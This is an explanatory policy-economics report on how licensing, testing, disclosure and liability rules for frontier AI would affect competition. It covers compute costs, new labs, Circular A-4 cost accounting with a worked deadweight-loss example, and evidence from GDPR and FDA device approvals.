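# How Licensing, Testing, Disclosure and Liability Rules for Frontier AI Affect Competition

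## Who builds frontier AI, and what keeps others out?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A handful of companies build them, spending billions of dollars a year. Some lawmakers and researchers worry that such a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone engineer an epidemic or attack a power grid. They have proposed four main kinds of rule to prevent this: licensing, mandatory testing, disclosure and liability. Such laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Complying with any of these rules takes money and time. If that burden falls hardest on the developers least able to bear it, a safety rule can shield established companies from competition.

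Suppose a law made every frontier developer keep ten people on safety work and spend $5 million a year on tests and paperwork. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). The $5 million would be about one eight-thousandth of that. In the same month, the former Google engineer Jeff Dean and three co-founders started Discovery Loop to build AI for research in science and engineering. In December, *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reported that the company had a team of 43 and had begun to share some early results with a few other firms. Ten safety staff would be nearly a quarter of that team.

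Discovery Loop had just raised $1.2 billion, so the $5 million expense itself would barely affect it. A rule that took up its engineers' time or made it wait for months could set it back badly. A startup with $10 million in the bank would struggle with the expense as well as the lost engineering time and the delay.

OpenAI is an incumbent, which here means an established firm that already sells frontier AI and has large revenue or a large parent company. A barrier to entry is a cost or restriction that makes it harder for a new firm to start competing. Some economists reserve the term for costs that newcomers pay and incumbents do not, but the wider sense fits this subject better because a rule that binds every firm equally can still burden a small one far more. This happens when the rule imposes a fixed compliance cost, which does not grow with the firm's output, like the cost of the ten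 staff above. A variable cost, such as a fee on each question a model answers, does grow with output, so a firm with few customers would pay little.

AI already rewards size in this way. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad 2026) points out that developing a model takes a large fixed outlay, while copying it costs little. But variable costs are also substantial, because answering customers' questions uses a lot of computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion.

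### Four kinds of rule

- Licensing means that a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. A developer that fails to get permission cannot buy its way past the refusal.
- A testing mandate obliges the developer to check its model for dangerous abilities, or to pay an outsider to do so. Unless the law also sets a pass mark, the developer still makes the decision to release.
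- Disclosure obliges the developer to publish certain facts or report them to an agency, such as its safety plan, its test results and any serious incidents. It sets no level of safety and relies on officials, customers and the press to react to what they learn.
- Liability makes the developer pay for harm that its model causes. It demands no approval in advance, but the developer has to carry the risk of a very large claim or find an insurer who will.

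Actual bills often combine them.

### Four groups of developer

The large incumbents include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of enormous older businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such businesses to draw on, but You and Bye find that they are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has. Incumbents in this industry can therefore be very recent arrivals. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

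Discovery Loop belongs to a second group, startups that have raised a great deal of money from investors but have little or no revenue. Investors call them "neolabs". Unlike most AI startups, they train their own models. This distinction matters when founders complain about regulation. Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* describes a June 2026 roundtable sponsored by a startup lobby group. One founder there complained of attempts to use regulation to widen the barrier to entry. Another wanted startups to get access to frontier models before the public does. The second complaint comes from a customer of the frontier developers, and the compliance duties in a frontier rule would not normally apply to such a firm.

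Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. These developers can be of any size. In October 2026 Mistral, a Paris company, released Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral has a science team of roughly 300 and trained the model in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own data centres. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and office tasks (Amazon, 2026). Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world and, by size, belongs with the incumbents. If a legislature exempted open-weight developers to help small outsiders, the exemption would cover Amazon too.

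Academic labs have the least computing power. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more from cloud companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites these figures and adds that Epoch AI found no notable 2024 models from universities. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites a count in which academia's share of large-scale models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

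Universities still do AI research, though. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers in the field used a median of four GPUs, so a modest lab can still publish work on large models, usually ones that others trained. Academic labs therefore matter to competition mostly as a source of ideas, trained people and independent scrutiny. A rule that reduced the supply of open models could hurt these labs even if it never applied to them directly.

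### What entry costs before any rule

The most quoted figure is the price of the final training run, the long computation that produces the model a company releases. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates, which count energy and a share of the hardware's cost. The most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as the run behind GPT-4 in 2023. Earlier work by Epoch AI on 45 frontier models found costs growing 2.4-fold a year, which would have produced roughly an eighteenfold rise over that period. Growth may have slowed, or the chart may miss some of the costliest recent runs, since estimates exist for only part of the field.

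Most of the cost of developing a frontier model comes before the final training run, from months of experiments, trial models and the production of training data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final runs. On these figures, a regulator who treats the cost of a final training run as the cost of competing at the frontier will underestimate it by a factor of about ten.

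Even those sums are out of date. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would last about eleven days, although much of Anthropic's computing serves customers that Discovery Loop does not yet have. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Further up the supply chain, Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

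Most of this money buys chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading labs had at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. At the low end of the scale, UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* describes what the university calls the most AI computing power in academia.

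| Who | Computing power | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.74 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
| Google DeepMind | about 1.58 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | about 1.19 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | about 1 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
| SpaceXAI | about 0.62 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
| University of Texas at Austin | more than 5,000 advanced GPUs | UT Austin |
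| Mistral, to train Large 4 | 4,000 GPUs | Franzen |
| Typical academic AI researcher, 2024 | about 4 GPUs | Allen and Taufer |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because a newer chip does the work of several H100s, and the estimates for the labs are rough (Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million). But even if each of the Texas chips counted as five H100s, the best-equipped university would still have less than 2% of OpenAI's computing power. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review commissioned by a group of governments, called unequal access to computing a main driver of the divide in AI research. Public programmes help a little. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of a shared national resource for AI research supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation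 awarded $35 million for a centre to run the pilot's successor.

A newcomer can rent chips instead of owning them. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. They pay very large monthly bills instead of construction costs, and investors may agree to cover those bills. Renting helps academics less. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be prohibitively expensive for them.

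Building frontier AI also depends on investors continuing to fund it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. It examines Anthropic, which announced plans for $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing. This is good evidence about a company with billions in sales, but lenders may treat a company with no sales differently.

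### Who gets in anyway

Many new labs are trying to enter despite these barriers. Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). It hopes to train AI with less data and computing, which would lower the barrier to entry. Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to build superintelligence with the methods Google's DeepMind used for game-playing programs, is valued at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

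Estimates of the number of neolabs and their funding vary widely. The investment firm Radical Ventures counts more than 40 that raised $40 billion over three years. *当估值变成招聘工具* (新浪科技, 2026) reports that another investor, Leonis Capital, counts 119 labs and $94.3 billion since 2024. Leonis includes robotics and AI for science, so many of its labs may never build a general-purpose frontier model. Both firms have a financial interest in startups, and Radical co-led Discovery Loop's round. Most of the labs on the Leonis list have no revenue, so the totals reflect investors' hopes. They show that well-known researchers can raise capital, but not that any of these labs will win customers from OpenAI.

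Finished models are better evidence, and those from Chinese companies stand out. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In the comparisons that Amazon published with its own model, Ergo, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, ahead of every closed model listed. But on Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Kimi scored only 13.1, compared with 20.5 for Ergo and 72.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Amazon ran those tests for a product launch, which gave it a reason to favor Ergo, but the private set still put Ergo 52 points behind Fable.

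These followers have spent far less than the leaders. Denain and Wu report from stock-market filings that Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research and development in the year to mid-2025, excluding hardware it owns, and that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. OpenAI's 2024 total was 23 times Z.ai's figure and 35 times MiniMax's. One possible explanation is that followers can avoid failed experiments by reading the leaders' papers or training on their models' output. Anthropic says MiniMax trained on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to show whether this explanation is right. If it is, getting within half a year of the frontier costs much less than reaching it, but depends on another company paying to get there first.

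AI revenue is more concentrated than AI capability. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. But a developer that gives its model away or sells it cheaply still limits what others can charge, even though it earns little. A buyer with an ordinary coding job may find Ergo or Kimi a good enough alternative, while one who needs very long tasks done has perhaps two or three suppliers to choose from.

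### What a rule adds

All of these costs exist even without a safety rule. To measure how a rule affects competition, an agency has to compare the world with the rule to the world without it. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on weighing a rule's benefits and costs, tells agencies to start from the world without the rule as a baseline. The rule's cost therefore excludes the billions that a startup must raise for chips and the cost of complying with duties that developers already have under state or EU law.

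The $5 million duty equals 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The share would have been 2.3% for Z.ai and 3.5% for MiniMax if the law had applied to them. A university lab with four GPUs faces no direct cost, because it would not train a model large enough for the rule to apply. The added barrier is highest for developers with just enough money to approach the frontier, the group that new competitors come from.

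Purely financial duties of a few million dollars probably don't matter for well-funded firms in a market that costs billions to enter. Restrictions can matter however much money a firm has, since a refused licence stops a startup with $1.2 billion as completely as one with $10 million. Losing a newcomer also matters more when a market has few serious contenders. A sixth lab could noticeably affect prices in a market with five leading labs, whereas one more firm would change nothing in a trade with a thousand.

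The amount of competition to expect without a rule also changes over time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, and the leading labs have been adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole. A rule that an agency drafts in 2027 will apply to the market of 2029, when entry could be far more expensive, or cheaper if a lab like Flapping Airplanes is right. The agency has to guess how many of today's neolabs would reach the frontier without the rule. If none would, a rule that stops them does not reduce competition at the frontier.

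## Does Circular A-4 count lost competition as a cost?

Circular A-4 counts part of the harm from lost competition as a cost. When a rule weakens competition and prices rise, some customers stop buying things that were worth more to them than they cost to supply. That lost value is a deadweight loss, which an agency should count as a cost. Other customers keep buying at the higher price, and their extra money goes to the sellers. The circular treats this as a transfer, which doesn't change society's total resources and so doesn't reduce the rule's net benefits. The transfer can be many times the deadweight loss, so a rule can cost buyers billions of dollars while the agency's analysis counts only a small part of that as a cost.

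### When an agency must do the analysis

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote Circular A-4 to guide the analysis that Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, requires of federal agencies. OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews that analysis. Graham, who headed OIRA in 2003, explained in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* that the circular covered "economically significant" rules, generally those with an effect on the economy of $100 million a year. A rule also qualifies if it would materially harm the economy, one of its sectors or any of several listed interests, including competition.

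Suppose a safety rule costs each of five leading labs $5 million a year. The total of $25 million is well short of the threshold. But if those labs had combined annual sales of $100 billion, a 0.1% price rise would move $100 million a year from buyers to sellers, and OIRA counts transfers towards the threshold. An agency that ignored competition could wrongly conclude that it didn't need to do a full analysis.

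The requirement applies to federal agencies' rules, not to state laws or acts of Congress. If Congress created an AI licence and told the Commerce Department to run it, the department's rule would need an analysis. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, issued by the acting head of OIRA (Clark, 2025), instructs agencies to compare such a rule with the world before the statute, so the department could not leave out the lost competition on the ground that Congress had caused it. The requirement also covers independent regulators, because an order of February 2025 brought them under the 1993 order.

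OMB issued Circular A-4 in September 2003 and replaced it on 9 November 2023. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). *Guidance Is Not Enough*, an article in the Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis, dates the return of the 2003 text to January 2025, while Dudley, a regulation scholar at George Washington University, dates it to February. President Trump ordered the change on 31 January in Executive Order 14192, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). OMB carried it out in a memorandum of 12 February, which appears on the White House list of OMB memoranda. That list shows no later memorandum on Circular A-4 up to June 2026, so the 2003 text is the relevant one.

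### What the 2003 text asks of agencies

Under the 2003 circular, agencies should generally avoid rules that increase market power for selected firms. Market power is a firm's ability to charge more than it could in a competitive market. This guidance is easy to apply to a rule that grants one company an exclusive right, but harder to apply to a frontier AI rule that binds every developer when only five can meet it. Because such a rule names no firms, an agency could argue that the warning does not apply.

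The circular also contains a "presumption against economic regulation". An agency must meet a particularly demanding burden of proof before it controls prices or output in a competitive market, imposes uniform quality standards where voluntary standards or disclosure would be adequate, or controls entry into a line of production. Entry controls escape the presumption if they are indispensable to protecting health and safety. The circular's example is the test that a commercial pilot has to pass. (Controls on shared resources such as fisheries and airwaves escape it too.)

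A frontier AI licence is a control on entry. Its defenders would invoke the safety exception, and the argument would then be about whether the licence is "indispensable". If mandatory testing would catch the same dangerous models without giving the government a veto, a licence would not be indispensable, even if it were useful. A testing mandate with a pass mark could face a similar presumption, because the agency would have to explain why disclosing the results was not enough. Disclosure and liability rules do not face this presumption, although they can also deter newcomers.

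Under Circular A-4, agencies should consider different duties for large and small firms, basing any difference on expected compliance costs or expected benefits. Large fixed costs are one reason for a difference, but the circular describes it as inefficient to burden one part of an industry more heavily only because that part can better afford it. Doing so could impose costs on the most productive firms that are out of proportion to the damage they cause.

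For AI, this means that OpenAI's revenue is no reason by itself to give it heavier duties. A small lab can ask for lighter ones by showing that its models are less dangerous, or that a given amount of safety costs more to achieve there. A small lab with a model as dangerous as OpenAI's has a much weaker claim, since the public gains as much from regulating it. (A separate law, the Regulatory Flexibility Act, makes agencies study the burden on small entities.)

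Later in the document, OMB separates costs from transfers, and this passage affects the accounting more than any other. OMB lists monopoly profits as a transfer. When a rule restricts supply and the price rises, the agency must leave the extra money that sellers collect out of its benefits and costs and discuss it separately, as a matter of who gains and who loses. The cost to society is the fall in total surplus, which is the amount by which a product's value to its buyers exceeds the price, plus the amount by which the price exceeds the seller's cost of supplying it.

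### The 2023 version and the competition guidance

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) was much more explicit about measurement. It told agencies to generally account for any change in market power that their rules caused, including effects on quality and on incentives to innovate. It also told them to look at neighbouring markets, which for AI would include cloud computing and the businesses that build products on other companies' models. In one example, which closely resembles frontier AI licensing, a licence meant to increase safety may keep newcomers out and let incumbents charge more than competitive prices. The agency should then ask whether the safety benefits outweigh the buyers' losses, and whether another option would preserve more competition. The circular also warned that large fixed costs can drive small firms out of a market, and that firms may change their behaviour to stay under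 a size threshold.

An agency could have misread the licensing example, because buyers' losses include the extra money they pay incumbents. If an agency counted all of those losses as a cost, it also had to count the incumbents' gain as a benefit. OMB required this consistency in its section on transfers, where it said that rules giving a private party monopoly profits cause transfers. The two versions agree on this point.

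The 2023 version was also weaker than its predecessor in one respect, because OMB left out the presumption against economic regulation. Crews (2023) asked OMB to restore it in *OMB Circular A-4 Leaves Out Most of the Regulatory Costberg*, a comment on the draft for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, but OMB did not. The return to the 2003 text therefore gave opponents of licensing a stronger principle to cite but removed the clearest instruction to measure the harm. Agencies still have a general duty to estimate significant gains and losses in surplus.

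In October 2023 OIRA published separate guidance on competition. Heather (2023), an official of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes it as a list of questions for agencies about whether a rule would change the number or range of competitors, alter the cost of entering or leaving the market, limit firms' ability to compete, or weaken their incentive to do so. OIRA also warned that detailed technical requirements can entrench incumbents and shut out innovative products, and it suggested performance standards that let firms choose their methods. A rule that required one particular test of every AI model could have these effects. They would be less likely under a rule that set a maximum level of risk and accepted any sound evidence, although a small lab might struggle to work out what evidence would satisfy the regulator.

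Heather welcomed most of this but complained that OIRA had ignored the cumulative effect of overlapping rules. The complaint is persuasive in the case of AI developers, who may face state, federal and European duties at once. Each new rule can appear affordable when an agency measures it against a baseline that already includes the others, even if a small lab cannot afford the total.

The guidance's current status is unclear. Executive Order 14192 revoked the 2023 circular along with "all accompanying" guidelines and documents, but it did not name the competition guidance, which OIRA had issued separately and slightly earlier. An agency can still ask the same questions under the 2003 text, since they are ordinary steps in estimating a change in surplus, but agencies may not do this work. *Guidance Is Not Enough* notes that most commenters on the 2023 revision focused more on its wording than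 on the work needed to carry it out.

### What the ten-for-one order changes

Executive Order 14192 requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings from repeals must offset the new rule's costs. Since fiscal year 2026, each agency has also had an annual cap on the net costs it may add. Agencies must still weigh benefits under the 1993 order, but even the benefit of preventing a catastrophe does not offset a rule's costs under the cap.

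This accounting includes lost competition only as far as Circular A-4 does. Clark tells agencies to estimate costs by the circular's methods, so the total includes deadweight loss but not monopoly profits. Agencies may also need to offset transfers that distort markets, but only to the extent of the inefficiency those transfers cause. If an agency cannot quantify a cost, it must describe the cost, explain why it is hard to quantify and ask the public for data. The weight given to that cost then depends, case by case, on how important and certain it is. An agency close to its cap has a reason to prefer the option with the lower measured cost. That could favour a licence with light paperwork over an expensive testing programme, even if the licence excludes more competitors.

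Discounting can also reduce the weight given to lost competition relative to compliance costs. Agencies must discount future costs at 7% a year, so a loss ten years from now counts for about half as much as the same loss today. Compliance costs begin immediately, while the harm from a competitor that never enters the market may take years to develop.

Clark is more generous to repeals. An agency that lifts a restriction on an activity can claim as savings the full surplus from that activity, minus fixed costs. If it abolished an AI licence, for example, it could claim the value of the models that new entrants would sell. But if the rule is recent, the savings should generally not exceed the costs that the agency first projected, unless there is credible new evidence. An agency that omitted lost competition when it imposed a licence might therefore have trouble counting restored competition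 as a saving when it later repeals the licence.

The order exempts national security regulations, so it may not apply to some AI safety rules. A rule qualifies for the exemption only if its analysis shows that national security is the rule's primary direct benefit and OIRA agrees that the rule meets further conditions. A rule against AI-assisted bioweapons might qualify, but the agency would still have to analyze it under Circular A-4.

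Without an exemption, the difficulty of issuing a rule depends largely on which agency writes it. Owens (2026), in *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, reports that agencies completed 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones in fiscal 2025. Agencies can save surplus repeals for later use, and a cabinet department counts as a single agency, so an AI office inside the Commerce Department could use the department's saved repeals. A new, free-standing AI regulator would have no old rules to repeal, so it would have to ask OMB for credits from another agency.

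### A worked example

Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year on frontier AI, treated here as 100 billion units at $1 each. A safety rule keeps some competitors out, and the remaining firms raise prices by 5%. The elasticity of demand is 1.5, meaning that purchases fall by 1.5% for each 1% rise in price. These numbers are illustrative. At the new price of $1.05, purchases fall by 7.5%, to 92.5 billion units.

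They pay five cents more than before on each of those 92.5 billion units. That comes to about $4.6 billion, which is the transfer to the sellers.

The deadweight loss comes from the 7.5 billion units that people no longer buy. We first assume that the old price equalled marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. A buyer who valued a unit at just over $1 loses almost nothing by going without it, and one who valued it at just under $1.05 loses almost five cents. If demand follows a straight line between those points, the average loss is 2.5 cents per unit, or about $0.19 billion in total.

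Frontier AI prices are unlikely to start at marginal cost, because developers also have to recover the cost of training. If instead 40 cents of each dollar was margin and 60 cents was marginal cost, each lost unit was worth at least $1 to its buyer and would have used only 60 cents of resources. Society therefore loses the 40-cent margin as well as the average of 2.5 cents. At 42.5 cents a unit, the total loss is about $3.2 billion, 17 times the earlier figure. A 40% margin is realistic, because Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic kept that share of its 2025 revenue after paying to run its models for customers.

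The general formula is:

deadweight loss = sales × elasticity × price rise × (starting margin + half the price rise)

The price rise and the margin are fractions of the original price. The table applies the formula to a smaller price rise as well.

| Price rise | Starting margin | Buyers lose | Sellers gain | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | $4,813 million | $4,625 million | $188 million |
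| 5% | 40% | $4,813 million | $1,625 million | $3,188 million |
| 1% | 0 | $993 million | $985 million | $8 million |
| 1% | 40% | $993 million | $385 million | $608 million |

Buyers lose the same amount from a price rise whatever the starting margin, but sellers gain less when the margin is high, because they give up profitable sales. An agency that assumes prices start at cost will find that a 1% price rise does almost no harm. With a 40% margin, the same rise costs society $608 million a year.

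This analysis assumes that weaker competition causes the whole 5% price rise. If part of the rise paid for something the rule required, such as staff to monitor how customers used a model, that part would count as a cost because it would pay for real resources.

The 2003 circular also treats cross-border payments differently, counting money that foreigners pay to Americans as a benefit in an analysis from the US perspective. Suppose that foreign customers make 30% of the purchases and that all the sellers are American. With no starting margin, a 5% price rise costs American buyers $3.4 billion and brings American sellers $4.6 billion. The damage to competition would then count as a net benefit of about $1.3 billion. With a 40% starting margin, it would be a net cost of about $1.7 billion.

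### What the example leaves out

Keeping a competitor out saves the money it would have spent, so an agency that lifts a restriction subtracts fixed costs from the savings. Suppose a new lab would have to spend $10 billion a year on chips and research, and its presence would prevent the 5% price rise. Society would avoid a $3.2 billion loss but use up $10 billion of resources. Lower prices alone could not justify that spending, so the economic case for the lab has to rest on what its research produces.

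That value could be large. If weaker competition slowed the improvement of AI models by one percentage point a year, models would be about 5% worse after five years than otherwise. If buyers spent $100 billion a year and valued the difference at 5% of that, they would lose $5 billion a year. No seller would receive that money, so it would be a real cost. The 2003 circular does say that innovation can be held back by slow approvals and by stricter standards for new facilities than for old ones. An AI rule that exempted models already on the market would resemble those stricter standards.

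However, reduced competition could either slow innovation or speed it up. Labs fund research in the hope of profit, and a lab that expects competitors to undercut it within months may invest less. Slowing some innovation may also be the purpose of a safety rule, if the innovation is a more dangerous model. An agency that cannot estimate the loss can use break-even analysis to find how large the loss would have to be to change its conclusion about the rule.

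Quality can fall without any change in price. An incumbent with fewer competitors might tighten its usage limits, answer more slowly or take less care of customers' data. The 5% in the example would not capture any of this.

The example also leaves out any loss of variety. A hospital that has to keep patient records on its own computers may need an open-weight model, and a cheaper subscription to a closed one would not help it. Sales figures are an especially poor guide here because a free open-weight model may add nothing to the $100 billion. If a rule led the developer to withdraw the model, some users would switch to paid services, and measured sales would rise even though those users would be worse off.

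## How much more heavily does regulation fall on small firms?

A simple formula gives the extra weight of a fixed compliance cost on a small firm. Call the yearly fixed cost F, the number of units the firm sells in a year q, and the extra compliance cost of each unit v. Then:

compliance cost per unit = F/q + v

Suppose a rule costs every developer $2 million a year plus one cent per dollar of sales. For a firm with sales of $20 million, the fixed part comes to 10 cents per dollar of sales and the total to 11 cents. For a firm with sales of $20 billion, the fixed part is a hundredth of a cent and the total is 1.01 cents.

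The fixed part doesn't change the cost of supplying one more unit, so it gives neither firm a reason to raise its price. It affects buyers by changing which firms are in the market. A firm enters only if:

expected profit > entry cost + F

Expected profit means profit before subtracting either of the costs on the right. A startup that expects $11 million a year, and whose entry cost works out at $10 million a year, would come out $1 million ahead without the rule and would enter. The $2 million duty would turn that gain into a $1 million loss, so the startup stays out. For a second startup that expects $1.1 billion a year against an entry cost of $1 billion, the duty makes almost no difference.

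A rule that costs $2 million to comply with deters only firms that expected to profit by less than $2 million. Many app store developers are in that position, but there may be no such firms in frontier AI, where entry costs are far higher.

Cost per unit is undefined for a lab with no sales yet, because q is zero. The relevant measure is how long the lab's money will last. A lab with $10 million in the bank would spend a fifth of that balance on the duty each year before making its first sale.

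### Mid-sized firms spend the most on compliance staff

In the best US data, the smallest firms do not bear the heaviest burden, which suggests that fixed costs are not all that matters. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much of each firm's wage bill went on regulation-related tasks. It rates 19,636 job tasks by how closely they relate to regulation and combines those ratings with wage records from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average share was 1.34% on the narrowest measure and 3.33% on one that included tax compliance.

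The share of their wage bill that firms spent on compliance rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. At firms of around 500, it was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest.

Fixed costs help explain why the burden falls above 500 employees. Large firms hire specialists who handle compliance more efficiently, and specialists' share of the work nearly triples between firms of 50 and firms of 5,000. The burden rises up to 500 employees because many rules exempt small firms or require less of them. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that agencies' enforcement efforts explained the rise.

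The low figure for the smallest firms therefore reflects their exemptions. It doesn't show that small firms comply cheaply when a rule does apply. A frontier AI law that applies to developers based on how much computation they use could cover a lab with 43 employees, no exemption and no compliance department.

The data also omit or obscure some of the costs that matter most to newcomers. They don't separately measure the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, and they exclude the cost of outside lawyers and abandoned investments. A firm that never opened because of regulation has no wage bill, so it can't appear in the data. The results may also depend on whether the burden is measured against wages or sales. Trebbi and colleagues cite a 1995 study that measured paperwork and tax compliance against sales, in which the smallest firms bore about twice the burden of the largest.

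Access to money may matter as much as headcount. Kalmenovitz (2023), in *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure*, estimated what each company spends on complying with federal paperwork rules. Companies with a heavier burden invested less, hired less and lobbied more, particularly if they were short of finance. This suggests that a neolab with $1.2 billion in the bank is less exposed than an older and larger company that cannot borrow.

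### How many firms stay out

The best-known evidence on how regulation affects market entry comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It restricts what firms may do with personal data and applies to any firm in the world that handles EU residents' data. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47.2%.

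The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages launches also prevents some successful ones. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would eventually lose 32% of their consumer surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

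This result is worrying for AI. If nobody can tell which of today's neolabs will matter, an agency can't assume a rule will deter only the unimportant ones.

However, compliance costs didn't cause the whole fall in entry. GDPR also made it harder to earn money from targeted advertising, and in a survey of 650 German app developers, 38% of those who relied on ads reported lower revenue. A frontier safety rule would not normally take away a developer's main source of income. The survey does support a role for compliance costs, although it reached only developers who had survived. One developer in seven had withdrawn an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app that was already built.

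The 47.2% figure also depends on a comparison over time. GDPR applied worldwide, so Janßen and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected apps to compare with, and some of the drop could come from other changes in the app market.

GDPR also affected competition through the choices of business customers. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. The sites tended to drop smaller suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Johnson and colleagues traced much of the increase to suppliers owned by Google and Facebook.

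A small supplier could have complied fully and still lost customers, because a website that fears a fine for its supplier's mistakes has a reason to choose a supplier it already knows. A bank could likewise choose an AI developer it already knows if a law made the bank responsible for the developer's failings. The effect may not last, though. AdExchanger's *Privacy regs like GDPR hurt competition in the short term, study finds* reported that websites' use of suppliers had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, but this doesn't show whether the smaller suppliers regained their share.

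### Waiting for approval

Waiting for approval reduces expected profit, and the loss grows with the size of the opportunity, so even a well-funded startup may decide not to enter the market.

The most detailed evidence comes from medical devices. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared the first firm to seek approval for a new kind of device with the firms that followed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 7.2 months, or 34%, longer to approve the first device. Stern estimated the cost of such a delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to go first. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the share of firms short of finance was 25% to 52% lower among first entrants than among followers.

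The delay arose mainly because neither the FDA nor the applicant knew what evidence would be good enough. Technical novelty explained little of it. After the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%.

A delay of 7.2 months could cost far more in AI, where followers can be as little as six months behind the frontier. If the model from the earlier example's startup, which expects $1.1 billion a year, will be obsolete by a fixed date, launching 7.2 months late costs the startup about $660 million. If every lab waits equally long, the incumbents' models also become obsolete more slowly, and the newcomer falls less far behind. Delays harm competition most when newcomers wait longer than incumbents.

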